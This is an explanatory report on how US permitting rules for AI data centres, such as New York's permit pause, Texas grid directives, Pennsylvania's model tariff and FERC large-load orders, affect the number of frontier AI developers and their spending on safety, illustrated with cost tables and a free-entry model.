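# How permitting rules for AI data centres affect the number of firms and their spending on safety

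## How AI data centres are approved, built and owned

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train AI models and run them for users. In the United States, where most of the largest sites are, a company needs approval from several public bodies to build a data centre, connect it to the electricity grid and start operating it. A *permitting rule* is any such requirement. The usual kinds are zoning, environmental permits and grid-connection terms. Some governments have added moratoria, which temporarily halt approvals, or fast lanes for favoured projects.

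Permitting rules exist mainly to protect land, water, air and other electricity customers. They can also change how many companies build large AI systems, how much those companies invest, and how much of that investment goes to safety. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) argued that power and permitting decisions should favour competition at every level of the AI industry, where it found barriers to entry high and rising.

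*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. A *frontier developer* is a firm that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A *hyperscaler* is a company that owns and runs very large data centres in many places, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### From farmland to working chips

The largest AI data centre now running is outside New Carlisle, a small town in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Amazon owns the chips there and Anthropic uses them, according to *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a record that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, regulatory filings and press reports.

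The project began with land. County officials first talked with Amazon in the spring of 2023, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Amazon company behind $11 billion St. Joseph County project, Gov. Holcomb announces*. That year a buyer acquired more than 600 acres of farmland through a shell company called Razor5, which the local press linked to Amazon, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. At this stage, only the buyer and the landowners make decisions.

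The next step is zoning, which local government controls. Amazon had an easy start because its site lies in an industrial park whose zoning dated from 2020. The county council approved the campus by seven votes to two on 13 August 2024, though satellite images had shown land clearing since February. The tax terms, according to Data Center Dynamics, were half off property tax for ten years and relief from about 85 per cent of the tax on the building shells over 35 years. A later proposal for another hyperscale data centre, on farmland just outside the park, needed a rezoning. The town council and the county's planning commission both opposed it, according to the local broadcaster ABC57's *SJC Area Plan Commission joins Town of New Carlisle in opposition*.

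The state decides on air pollution, and a large data centre needs a permit for the diesel generators it keeps for power cuts. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management published a draft permit in October 2024, held a public meeting on 5 December and took written comments until 9 December. Its *Notice of Public Meeting* (2024) states that the department had no authority over zoning, odour or noise, and refers residents to local officials on those matters. Expansion starts the process again, and in May 2026 Amazon filed for an air permit covering 14 more buildings. The department's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) concerns a change to an operating permit that Amazon holds at New Carlisle.

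A data centre's effects on water can require the involvement of more authorities. Construction of an Amazon campus at New Carlisle would affect six ditches and streams and two wetlands, and the Indiana Department of Environmental Management (2026) was still inviting comments in July 2026, eighteen months after Amazon first applied. If a project affects federally protected wetlands, the US Army Corps of Engineers must also issue a permit. The neighbouring City of South Bend (2024) was responsible for sewage, and put a wastewater agreement with Amazon before its Board of Public Works in December 2024.

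The company also asks the local utility for a certain amount of power. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry that load at the busiest hour, what it must upgrade, and who pays. The utility sets the connection date, and a state commission approves the terms. In February 2025, Indiana's commission approved terms for Indiana Michigan Power that apply to any new facility of 70 megawatts (MW) or more, and to any company with 150 MW across several sites. A customer that plans to cut its contracted peak by more than a fifth must now get the commission's approval. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that the utility expected its peak load in the state to rise from 2,800 MW to more than 7,000 MW by 2030.

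The federal government has no general licence for AI data centres, but particular laws, chiefly on air, water and federal land or funding, can require federal permits or reviews. A White House assessment in January 2025 gave rough durations: about four years for a new transmission line, about four for a full federal environmental impact statement, and one and a half to two for an Army Corps wetlands permit. A company can usually pursue these at the same time, so the slowest one determines the total wait. The assessment's often-repeated median of five years for "interconnection" appears to describe power plants joining the grid, and is a poor guide to how long a data centre waits.

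Construction at New Carlisle was quick by comparison. Epoch AI puts the first seven buildings in operation by June 2025, sixteen months after land clearing began, and eighteen buildings by October 2026, with 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024, which would shorten the first phase to about nine months. Estimates of how long a permitting rule delays a project therefore depend on which date is counted as the start.

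### Builder, owner and model developer

At New Carlisle one company holds the site and the chips, and another trains models on them. Other sites involve more companies. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, is part of Stargate, a programme of sites for OpenAI. Its builder, the data centre developer Crusoe (2024), announced a $3.4 billion joint venture there with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. According to the technology commentator Siegler, JPMorgan lends to the venture, Oracle leases the site for 15 years and pays for the Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the chips from Oracle. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2024 that Microsoft was also an intermediary between Oracle and OpenAI. A planned Stargate campus in New Mexico has a similar structure: STACK Infrastructure (2025) is the builder, funds managed by Blue Owl are the investors, and Oracle has promised the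 capacity.

The three largest sites in November 2026, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, show how the roles can fall:

| Site | Power for computing | Who builds or owns the site | Who owns the chips | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, with part rented to Anthropic |
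| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Crusoe, with Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Oracle | OpenAI |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Larger sites are under construction. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028 and New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW. These are outside estimates, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

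Permitting rules usually apply to the company that builds a data centre, even when another company will use it. In November 2026, the data centre company Applied Digital leased 150 MW to an unnamed hyperscaler, with delivery dependent on utility arrangements and regulatory approvals, according to CNA's *Applied Digital signs $5.4 billion AI data center lease with hyperscaler*. As the landlord, Applied Digital handles the permits while the hyperscaler waits for the capacity.

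Concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, can rise among data centre owners while the number of frontier developers stays the same. Suppose a costly new permit drives four of ten owners out of business and the other six take over their sites. Five frontier developers who rented from the ten can still rent from the six, so the number of developers hasn't changed. They may pay more, and some may have to rent from competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also trains rival models. Chips can also move from one developer to another without being sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI built its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, for its own models and agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic.

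### Who owns compute and who rents it

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. These shares include some compute that investors or site developers partly own through joint ventures, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes it to the technology company.

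Use is a different matter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) count chips as multiples of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip:

| Frontier developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
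| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that it is unclear which used more compute. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date. Epoch AI suggests that smaller model developers, openly released models and uses such as video, biology and recommendation systems make up much of the rest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute was growing faster than the world total.

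### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is a count of firms, but it gives large and small firms the same weight. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* gives larger firms more weight by squaring each firm's market share in per cent and adding up the squares. Five equal firms have 20 per cent each, so the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one leaves and the rest split its business evenly, the four remaining firms have 25 per cent each and the index rises to 4 × 25² = 2,500. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000. For *n* equal firms, the index is 10,000 divided by *n*.

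Unequal shares raise the concentration index. If the five developers in the table were the whole market, their shares of compute would be about 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent and the index would be about 2,220, the same as for four and a half equal firms. The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. Measured against all AI compute in the world, of which they use less than half, the same five firms contribute fewer than 560 points to the index. A claim that a rule "raises concentration" therefore means little unless it specifies the market and whether the shares are of ownership, use or sales.

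### Fixed, sunk and per-megawatt costs

A *fixed entry cost* is one that a firm must pay to enter the market, whatever the size of its project. A *per-megawatt charge* rises in proportion to the project's power demand. Suppose a newcomer must pay $20 million for environmental studies before its first site can open. That is $200,000 per megawatt for a 100 MW site and $20,000 per megawatt for a 1,000 MW site. CleanSpark, a former Bitcoin miner that now builds AI data centres, puts a landlord's project cost at $10–12 million per megawatt, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CleanSpark secures USD 6.6 billion AI data center lease*. At that cost, the studies would add about 2 per cent to the small project and 0.2 per cent to the large one, whereas a charge of $200,000 per megawatt would add about 2 per cent to both.

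Epoch's estimate of $39.3 billion for New Carlisle works out at about $38 million per megawatt, more than three times CleanSpark's figure. Most of the difference is presumably chips and servers. Even a large permit fee is small compared with that total. A developer that rents pays the fee only through a somewhat higher rent, so a fixed cost for the builder can become close to a per-megawatt charge for the developer.

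A *sunk cost* is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves. Studies, legal fees and a grid upgrade that serves one site are almost entirely sunk. Land is not, since the firm can sell it. Buildings and chips fall in between. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, observes that a data centre can stay useful after a slump in AI while the processors inside it lose value fast. Costs that are both fixed and sunk deter newcomers most, because a firm that is unsure of success has to commit money it cannot recover if it fails.

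Even without permitting rules, training an AI model is a large one-off expense and running it for one more customer is cheap. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, connect this cost structure with a long-standing finding that high fixed and low marginal costs favour a few large firms. They also report the contrary view, that open data and more efficient training methods let small firms in. On either view, a permitting rule adds to existing barriers and may account for only a modest share of them.

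### What counts as safety investment

*Safety investment* is the money, staff, compute and time that a firm spends on making AI systems less likely to cause harm. Company accounts have no single line for it, and outsiders can see some parts of it more clearly than others.

| Part | What it includes | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Chip time for studying and correcting how models behave | Estimates of total compute; the safety share only if the firm publishes it |
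| Staff | Researchers and engineers who work on safety | Names on papers, job advertisements, departures; not how people divide their time |
| Testing | Trials for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Published results and outside evaluators' reports; not private tests |
| Security | Protection of models against theft and misuse | Very little, apart from breaches that become public |
| Delay accepted | Postponing a training run or release to finish safety work | Announced delays; rarely the real reason |

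OpenAI has disclosed its total data centre power for three successive years, and Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that in 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and half to serving users. These figures don't show how much of the research and training compute went to safety. Researchers studying whether a permitting rule changed safety investment must usually rely on indirect measures such as headcounts or published tests, which a firm can improve without improving safety.

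The word *accepted* in the last row of the table matters because a firm that waits a year for a substation is not investing in safety just by waiting. It may use the year for more testing, or to make its next model more capable on the chips it already has.

### Why private safety spending can fall short

When a firm decides whether to adopt a safety measure, it compares the cost with the losses it would itself avoid. If an AI system causes serious harm, much of the loss may fall on people who neither own the firm nor buy from it. Economists call such a loss an *external cost*.

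Suppose a developer would bear one fifth of any harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, and can buy three safety programmes at $10 million each. The first would prevent $60 million of expected harm, the second $30 million and the third $15 million. Society would gain from all three. But the developer would save only $12 million, $6 million and $3 million, so it would pay for only the first. It would therefore spend too little on safety, even though it is neither careless nor badly informed.

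The size of the shortfall depends on the fraction of the harm the firm bears. Strict liability, insurance and demanding customers raise that fraction, and at two thirds the developer in the example would buy all three programmes, though only just. Very large harms lower the fraction, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Competition may increase the shortfall if a firm that stops to test falls behind one that does not.

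## Identifying what a rule charges, delays or limits

Competition is one reason a developer may spend too little on safety, and a permitting rule can change how much competition the developer faces. Estimating that change requires knowing what the rule makes companies pay, how long it makes them wait, and which companies it exempts. Headlines about a "moratorium" rarely include all of this. For example, New York's order of July 2026 combines a pause in permits with a list of exemptions, and it led to a recommended but voluntary payment.

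### Seven kinds of provision

Most rules for data centres are made up of the following parts.

| Part of a rule | What it does | Which projects it burdens or helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Charges every project the same sum | Burdens small projects more per megawatt |
| Per-megawatt charge | Charges a sum that rises with power demand | Burdens all sizes equally per megawatt |
| Delay | Makes a project wait | Burdens firms that have no other site to use in the meantime |
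| Size threshold | Applies stricter rules above a certain size | Spares projects below the line |
| Cap | Limits how large a site, or a firm's total capacity, may be | Burdens only the largest projects or firms |
| Moratorium | Stops approvals for a time | Burdens firms without an approval; protects sites already running |
| Fast lane | Speeds up approval for projects that qualify | Depends on the conditions for qualifying |

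If a rule charges a fixed sum *F* plus *t* dollars per megawatt, a project of *q* megawatts pays *F*/*q* + *t* per megawatt. Only *F*/*q* shrinks as the project grows, so a rule with no fixed part gives large projects no cost advantage, however much it charges.

A rule can cap individual sites or firms, or it can set a *capacity quota*, which limits the total capacity a jurisdiction will approve and divides it among applicants. None of the state and federal rules below does either, but Singapore has rationed new capacity and the Netherlands has restricted its largest sites.

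Many rules also exempt existing facilities or earlier applications, a practice lawyers call *grandfathering*. The exemption can matter more than the charge itself because it determines which companies pay.

### New York's pause and its $1 million per megawatt

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, making New York the first US state to pause data centre permits statewide. The state's environmental department must hold applications to build or expand facilities of 50 MW or more until the Department of Public Service completes a statewide environmental review. Applications that the environmental department had already found complete can go ahead, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), and local governments can still issue their own permits.

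Nobody outside the government can tell how long the pause will last. The governor's press release described a pause of up to a year, but the order itself sets no deadline for the review, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). The legal news site Mondaq reports that the state intends to combine the review with an existing proceeding on grid costs. In that proceeding, the department's staff have until 12 February 2027 just to publish a proposal, according to the National Law Review. An open-ended wait is harder to finance than a one-year wait because the company can't promise lenders or tenants a date.

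The pause affects a lot of capacity. *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (WXXI News, 2026) reported 30 pending applications in New York, and by May data centres had asked the state's grid operator for nearly 12,000 MW. Many of these projects may never be built.

The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and names Empire AI, the state's research consortium. A university group could therefore build a large AI cluster during the pause, while a start-up with the same plans would have to wait.

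The payment came later, and it is voluntary, according to Infobae's *Nueva York fija en USD 1 millón por megavatio la inversión comunitaria* (2026). The order told the state's economic development agency to help towns negotiate with developers. CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* reports that in September the agency recommended that towns seek at least $1 million for every megawatt of utility demand. The benchmark for a 50 MW site would be $50 million. The town and the developer would negotiate when and how the developer pays, according to WKBW's *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*. Hochul has since gone further, suggesting in a campaign speech that companies should pay the full amount.

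At that rate, a 100 MW site pays $100 million and a 1,000 MW site pays $1 billion. A developer had planned a 1,000 MW data centre in East Fishkill, which could have been the largest in the state, until the town board passed a three-year moratorium in June, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026).

The billion-dollar payment is the same charge per megawatt that the 100 MW site pays. At CleanSpark's figure of $10–12 million per megawatt, the payment would add 8 to 10 per cent to the cost of either project. It may well reduce the number of data centres in New York, but it gives large ones no advantage over small ones.

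Negotiation could make the charge differ between companies. A town that badly wants a 1,000 MW project may give its developer a discount that a smaller company would not get, much as Amazon obtained tax relief at New Carlisle. The timing of payments also matters, because $100 million spread over ten equal yearly payments costs about $67 million in today's money for a company that pays 8 per cent a year for its capital. Since the benchmark counts utility demand, a developer that generates some of its own power might argue that it owes less. Researchers would need the signed agreements to know whether the charge is the same for everyone.

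### The legislature's 20 MW bill

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports votes of 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the bill would stop state permits for new data centres of 20 MW or more for one year. It counts anything of 1 MW or more as a data centre, and its renewable-energy and labour requirements would start at 5 MW. Large sites would have to fund programmes for the host community, whereas the governor's order leaves this funding to negotiation.

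The order and the bill also exempt different companies. The order lets a developer proceed if it has a complete application but has not broken ground, whereas the bill would stop it. If a developer has started building but still needs a state permit for which its application is incomplete, the order stops it and the bill would exempt it. The bill would also exempt renewals and modifications of existing approvals, which favours companies that already run data centres in the state.

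The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the bill. This preference is weak evidence on whether 20 MW or 50 MW is the better threshold for competition among frontier developers, because the sites they want are many times larger than either. The lower threshold would mostly affect smaller data centre companies and their customers. Hochul had not acted on the bill by 23 November and had until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

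### Texas, Oregon and the local moratoria

Texas has halted approvals through letters from Governor Greg Abbott. On 3 August 2026 he paused a group of large grid connections called Batch Zero. On 14 September he ordered an audit of data centres' water use, and a week later he told the state's environmental commission to halt data centre permits until the grid operator, ERCOT, finishes a statewide audit. The National Law Review's account of these directives gives no minimum size and no fixed end date.

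It mentions no exemption for earlier applicants either. The ERCOT audit covers projects already in the connection process, so a company has gained nothing by applying early. In New York, a company with a complete application was exempt from the pause.

Abbott also instructed the utility commission to make data centres pay in full for the grid equipment they need. Companies can expect to make non-refundable payments towards construction, provide financial security, and sign long contracts with minimum bills. Those costs would remain after the halt ends. He plans to ask the legislature, which meets on 12 January 2027, to write these requirements into law and to phase out some tax incentives.

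An earlier Texas law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, imposes a fixed cost. It covers new connections of 75 MW or more and requires a fee of at least $100,000 for the first grid study. At the minimum fee, a 75 MW site pays about $1,333 per megawatt and a 1,000 MW site pays $100. Even for the smaller site, the fee is only about 0.01 per cent of the construction cost, so it would not keep anyone out. The law's other requirements probably matter more. A developer must provide financial security, show that it controls the site, and disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. Sites that connect after 2025 must also accept power cuts in a grid emergency.

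In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause data centre permits, after a ban on projects involving state land. Data Center Dynamics' *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the result a de facto moratorium. Until the regulator specifies a project size and a cut-off date, it is unclear how long the pause will delay projects or which ones it covers, and any estimate of its effect on competition would be a guess.

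Local governments have restricted data centres more often than states have. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict them. The National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026) reports that Denver and Seattle adopted one-year moratoria, and that Oklahoma City stopped new data centres until the end of 2026 or until it changes its zoning code, whichever comes first. It also reports that Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause. At least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium by late October, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national one.

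The number of laws, 530, is a poor measure of their combined effect because a ban has no effect in a town where nobody planned to build. East Fishkill's moratorium, by contrast, blocked 1,000 MW.

### Deposits and minimum bills

A *tariff* is the published set of prices and terms on which a utility serves its customers. Many utilities now have separate tariffs for very large users, like the one in Indiana that begins at 70 MW. Their two main purposes are to keep other customers from paying for a substation if the data centre never opens, and to remove speculative projects from the queue. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, found the second goal spreading among the states.

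Pennsylvania's utility commission published a model tariff in May 2026, which the law firm K&L Gates describes in *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026). The tariff is guidance, and each utility still has to propose its own terms. It applies to a customer of 50 MW or more, and to closely located customers that together reach 100 MW. These thresholds are based on the site's gross load, so a developer can't get below them by installing its own generators. Existing customers keep their old terms, except for any new load they add.

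Under the model, a large customer pays for grid improvements that the utility would not otherwise need. It also pays a demand charge, a monthly fee based on peak use, for at least 80 per cent of its contracted capacity. A customer that contracts for 100 MW but has a peak use of 40 MW pays for 80 MW. The first contract lasts at least five years, after a build-up period of three to five years. A customer that leaves early, or cuts its capacity by more than a fifth, owes an exit fee.

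Nearly all of these costs rise with size, including the cost of grid studies, which the model divides among applicants according to their load. One item favours large sites. It is a yearly contribution to programmes that help low-income households with their bills, set at $250,000 for a customer of 25 to 75 MW and $1 million for a customer of 500 MW or more. A 50 MW site therefore pays $5,000 per megawatt each year, and a 1,000 MW site pays $1,000. The difference is tiny compared with construction costs of $10 million or more per megawatt.

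The financial security is a more serious burden for newcomers, even though the sum grows with the project. Suppose two companies each need $50 million of security for identical sites under the same tariff. A hyperscaler with excellent credit pays a bank 1 per cent a year to guarantee the sum, which costs $500,000 a year. A newcomer that no bank will guarantee has to borrow the cash at 10 per cent and leave it with the utility, which costs $5 million a year, ten times as much. Pennsylvania's model lets a customer's financial sponsor provide the security, so a small builder may be able to reduce this cost by using a strong backer's credit.

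Minimum bills can have a similar effect. A hyperscaler can fill a half-empty building with work from its other sites, while a company with one site and one tenant has no other work to move there.

Deposits can also help a serious newcomer. If speculators have filled the queue with projects they will never build, a deposit that drives them out moves everyone else closer to a connection. Whether a tariff helps or hurts entry overall depends on how much of the queue is speculative and on the newcomer's borrowing costs.

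### Federal fast lanes

President Trump's Executive Order 14318, signed in July 2025, aims to speed up federal reviews of large AI data centres. It replaced President Biden's Executive Order 14141. It defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work, and such a project can qualify for faster treatment. So can the power lines, turbines and other components that serve it, if the sponsor has committed at least $500 million. A 60 MW data centre falls outside the definition, so it cannot qualify however much its owner spends.

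The order charges small projects nothing, but it can still put them at a disadvantage. Developers of all sizes compete for the same turbines, builders and tenants, and a tenant in a hurry will choose the site that opens first. This effect is limited to projects that need a federal permit or review. Many small projects don't, so faster federal permitting would make no difference to them.

Under New York's order and the federal one, a medium-sized project, such as a 75 MW site, is subject to the state's pause but too small for federal help. A 40 MW site is too small for the pause to apply. A 150 MW site is subject to the pause but may get its federal permits sooner. Faster federal permits can't end the pause, but they could save time once New York starts issuing permits again.

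### What FERC decided on large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the high-voltage grid across state lines. On 18 June 2026 it ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify its rules for connecting large users or propose new ones. In its fact sheet, FERC describes the orders as a way to connect large users faster while keeping power reliable and affordable. The orders did not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes, and they left siting and retail prices to the states.

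Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals that all six operators have since filed. PJM, the largest operator, which serves Pennsylvania, Virginia and other eastern states, wants to study power plants and large users together in a 12-month cycle. It would connect some users sooner if they can cut their demand within five minutes of an instruction. A user that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. Access to this faster service depends on flexibility instead of size, so it may suit a site that trains models, which can pause its work, better than one that answers users' questions all day. New York's operator proposes a threshold of 50 MW and would count sites within two miles of each other as one if they are also close together on the grid.

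The proposal from the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, would favour smaller projects. Customers across the region would share the cost of grid upgrades for a new connection point, up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. Above 50 MW, the $25 million limit applies. If upgrades cost $400,000 per megawatt, the region would pay the full $20 million for a 50 MW site, but only $25 million of the $400 million for a 1,000 MW site. The developer would pay the other $375 million, or $375,000 per megawatt. A very large developer might pay less by using several connection points, because the limit applies to each one.

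These are proposals, and FERC may reject them. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission found the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory. *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reports that by the end of November developers faced more fragmented rules than ever. This fragmentation may act as a fixed cost, because a company needs lawyers and engineers who know each region's rules, and a firm with twenty sites can pay less per site for them than a firm with one.

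### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger size | Cost or requirement | Exemptions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW | Pause in state environmental permits; separate voluntary benchmark of $1 million per MW | Applications complete before 14 July; research, education, medical and manufacturing sites | In force; no deadline in the order |
| New York Responsible Data Center Development Act | 20 MW for the pause; 1 and 5 MW for other duties | One-year pause; compulsory community programmes | Projects already under construction; renewals and modifications; research, education, medical and manufacturing sites | Passed; no decision by the governor as of 23 November |
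| Texas directives | None stated | Halt in permits; full payment for grid equipment to follow | None stated | Issued August–September; no fixed end date |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Study fee of at least $100,000; financial security; emergency power cuts | Sites connected before 2026 escape the emergency cuts | Law since 2025 |
| Oregon permit pause | None stated | Pause in state environmental permits | None stated | Requested by the governor |
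| Pennsylvania model tariff | 50 MW, or 100 MW for neighbouring customers together | Grid upgrades; security; 80% minimum bill; exit fee; $250,000–$1 million a year | Existing customers, except for new load | Guidance to utilities since May |
| Executive Order 14318 | More than 100 MW | Faster federal review | Smaller sites get no benefit | Signed July 2025 |
| Southwest Power Pool proposal | Each new or modified connection point | Developer pays for upgrades above the lesser of $500,000 per MW or $25 million | Upgrades below that limit | Before FERC |

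Few of these rules contain a large fixed charge. The explicit fixed charges, in Texas and Pennsylvania, are small, and the larger sums rise with a project's power demand. A claim that permitting costs shut out small firms therefore has to rest mainly on other burdens, such as the studies and legal work that the rules make necessary, long waits, or newcomers' higher borrowing costs.

### An example rule

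The real rules differ in too many ways to serve as a common example, and several may soon change. The sections that follow use an invented one, modelled loosely on New York's. One state adopts it, and its terms apply to every new data centre site of 50 MW or more:

- The developer pays $20 million for an environmental and grid review, whatever the size of the site, and cannot recover the money if it abandons the project.
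- It pays the host community $1 million per megawatt. Unlike New York's benchmark, this payment is compulsory and leaves no room for negotiation.
- It waits one year after completing its application before it may build.
- Developers whose applications were complete before the rule took effect are exempt from all three requirements.

| Size of site | Review | Per-megawatt charge | Total | Total per megawatt |
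|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 MW | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 MW | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million | $1.40 million |
| 100 MW | $20 million | $100 million | $120 million | $1.20 million |
| 1,000 MW | $20 million | $1,000 million | $1,020 million | $1.02 million |

The firm with the 1,000 MW site pays $180,000 less per megawatt than the firm with the 100 MW site, entirely because of the review. An earlier applicant with a 100 MW site saves the full $120 million and can start a year sooner than a newcomer with an identical plan. The table leaves out the cost of the one-year wait, which depends on what a year of computing is worth to the firm.

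## Estimating how many firms a fixed cost keeps out

Under the example rule, a newcomer with a 100 MW site owes $120 million before it sells anything. It will enter only if it expects to earn back that sum and its other entry costs, and its earnings depend on how many rivals it faces. Economists often use a free-entry model to estimate how many firms will enter. In this model, firms keep joining a market until the next one would lose money.

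### The free-entry model

Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same service, such as access to an AI model, and each chooses how much to sell. The price *P* falls in a straight line as total sales *Q* rise, so *P* = *a* − *bQ*. Here *a* is the highest price any buyer would pay and *b* is how fast the price falls. Serving one more unit costs *c*. If a firm sells *q* and its rivals together sell *R*, its profit before fixed costs is

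(*a* − *b*(*q* + *R*) − *c*) × *q*.

The firm raises *q* until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when *a* − *c* − *bR* − 2*bq* = 0. Because the firms are identical, the rivals' sales *R* equal (*n* − 1)*q*, and so

*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1)).

At that quantity, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). Multiplying this margin by *q* gives each firm's profit before its fixed cost:

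(*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²) = *S*/(*n* + 1)², where *S* = (*a* − *c*)²/*b*.

*S* measures the size of the market and equals four times what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs. A firm with a fixed entry cost of *F* enters only if *S*/(*n* + 1)² is at least *F*.

This example uses an invented market with *S* = 900, in billions of dollars over the life of the investment. The last column of the table is for an assumed fixed cost of 20 per firm.

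| Firms | Profit of each, before fixed cost | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Buyers' gain | Total gain to buyers and firms, after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.25 | 3,333 | 253.1 | 361.9 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,500 | 288 | 352 |
| 5 | 25 | 2,000 | 312.5 | 337.5 |
| 6 | 18.37 | 1,667 | 330.6 | 320.8 |

The market can support a fifth firm only while the fixed cost *F* is at most 25, a fourth while *F* is at most 36, and a third while *F* is at most 56.25. At *F* = 20, the market has five firms. A permit that adds 0.5 to *F* lowers their profits slightly and changes nothing else. A permit that adds 6 raises *F* to 26, which is more than a fifth firm would earn before paying the fixed cost, so the market has only four firms.

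This result applies to firms deciding whether to enter. A new permit cost would not drive out an existing fifth firm, because a firm that has already spent its 20 will stay as long as its sales cover its running costs. The permit cost would keep out a newcomer, including one that might have replaced a failed firm.

In practice nobody knows *F* to within half a billion dollars. A market with five firms is consistent with any *F* from 18.37 to 25. If every value in that range is equally likely, adding 0.5 to *F* has about a 7.5 per cent chance (0.5/6.63) of removing a firm. When there are many firms, *n* + 1 is roughly the square root of *S*/*F*, so a 10 per cent rise in *F* lowers *n* + 1 by about 5 per cent.

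A per-megawatt charge instead raises *c*, which shrinks *S*. If the gap between *a* and *c* narrows by 5 per cent, *S* falls to 812 and the fifth firm still earns 22.6. That firm stays out only once the gap has narrowed by almost 11 per cent.

Losing a firm may not make society poorer, even leaving safety aside. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2009), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, cite a result that Mankiw and Whinston proved in 1986. Part of an entrant's profit comes from business it takes from existing firms, which is no gain to society, while its fixed cost is a real expense. In the table, buyers lose 24.5 when the fifth firm disappears, but the total gain rises from 337.5 to 352. If the extra 6 per firm is a payment to a town, the total gain stays at 352 because the money only changes hands. If it pays for consultants' time, the four remaining firms use up another 24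 and the total gain falls to 328.

### Permitting costs and the cost of reaching the frontier

Whether a permit is more like the extra 0.5 or the extra 6 depends on the firm's other sunk costs. Marty and Warin put the computing needed to train a leading model at tens of millions of dollars. Compared with that, $20 million of environmental studies would be a serious barrier. But Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle implies that a working 1,000 MW data centre costs about $38 billion, including chips, and $20 million is about 0.05 per cent of that. A developer also pays for researchers, data and failed training runs.

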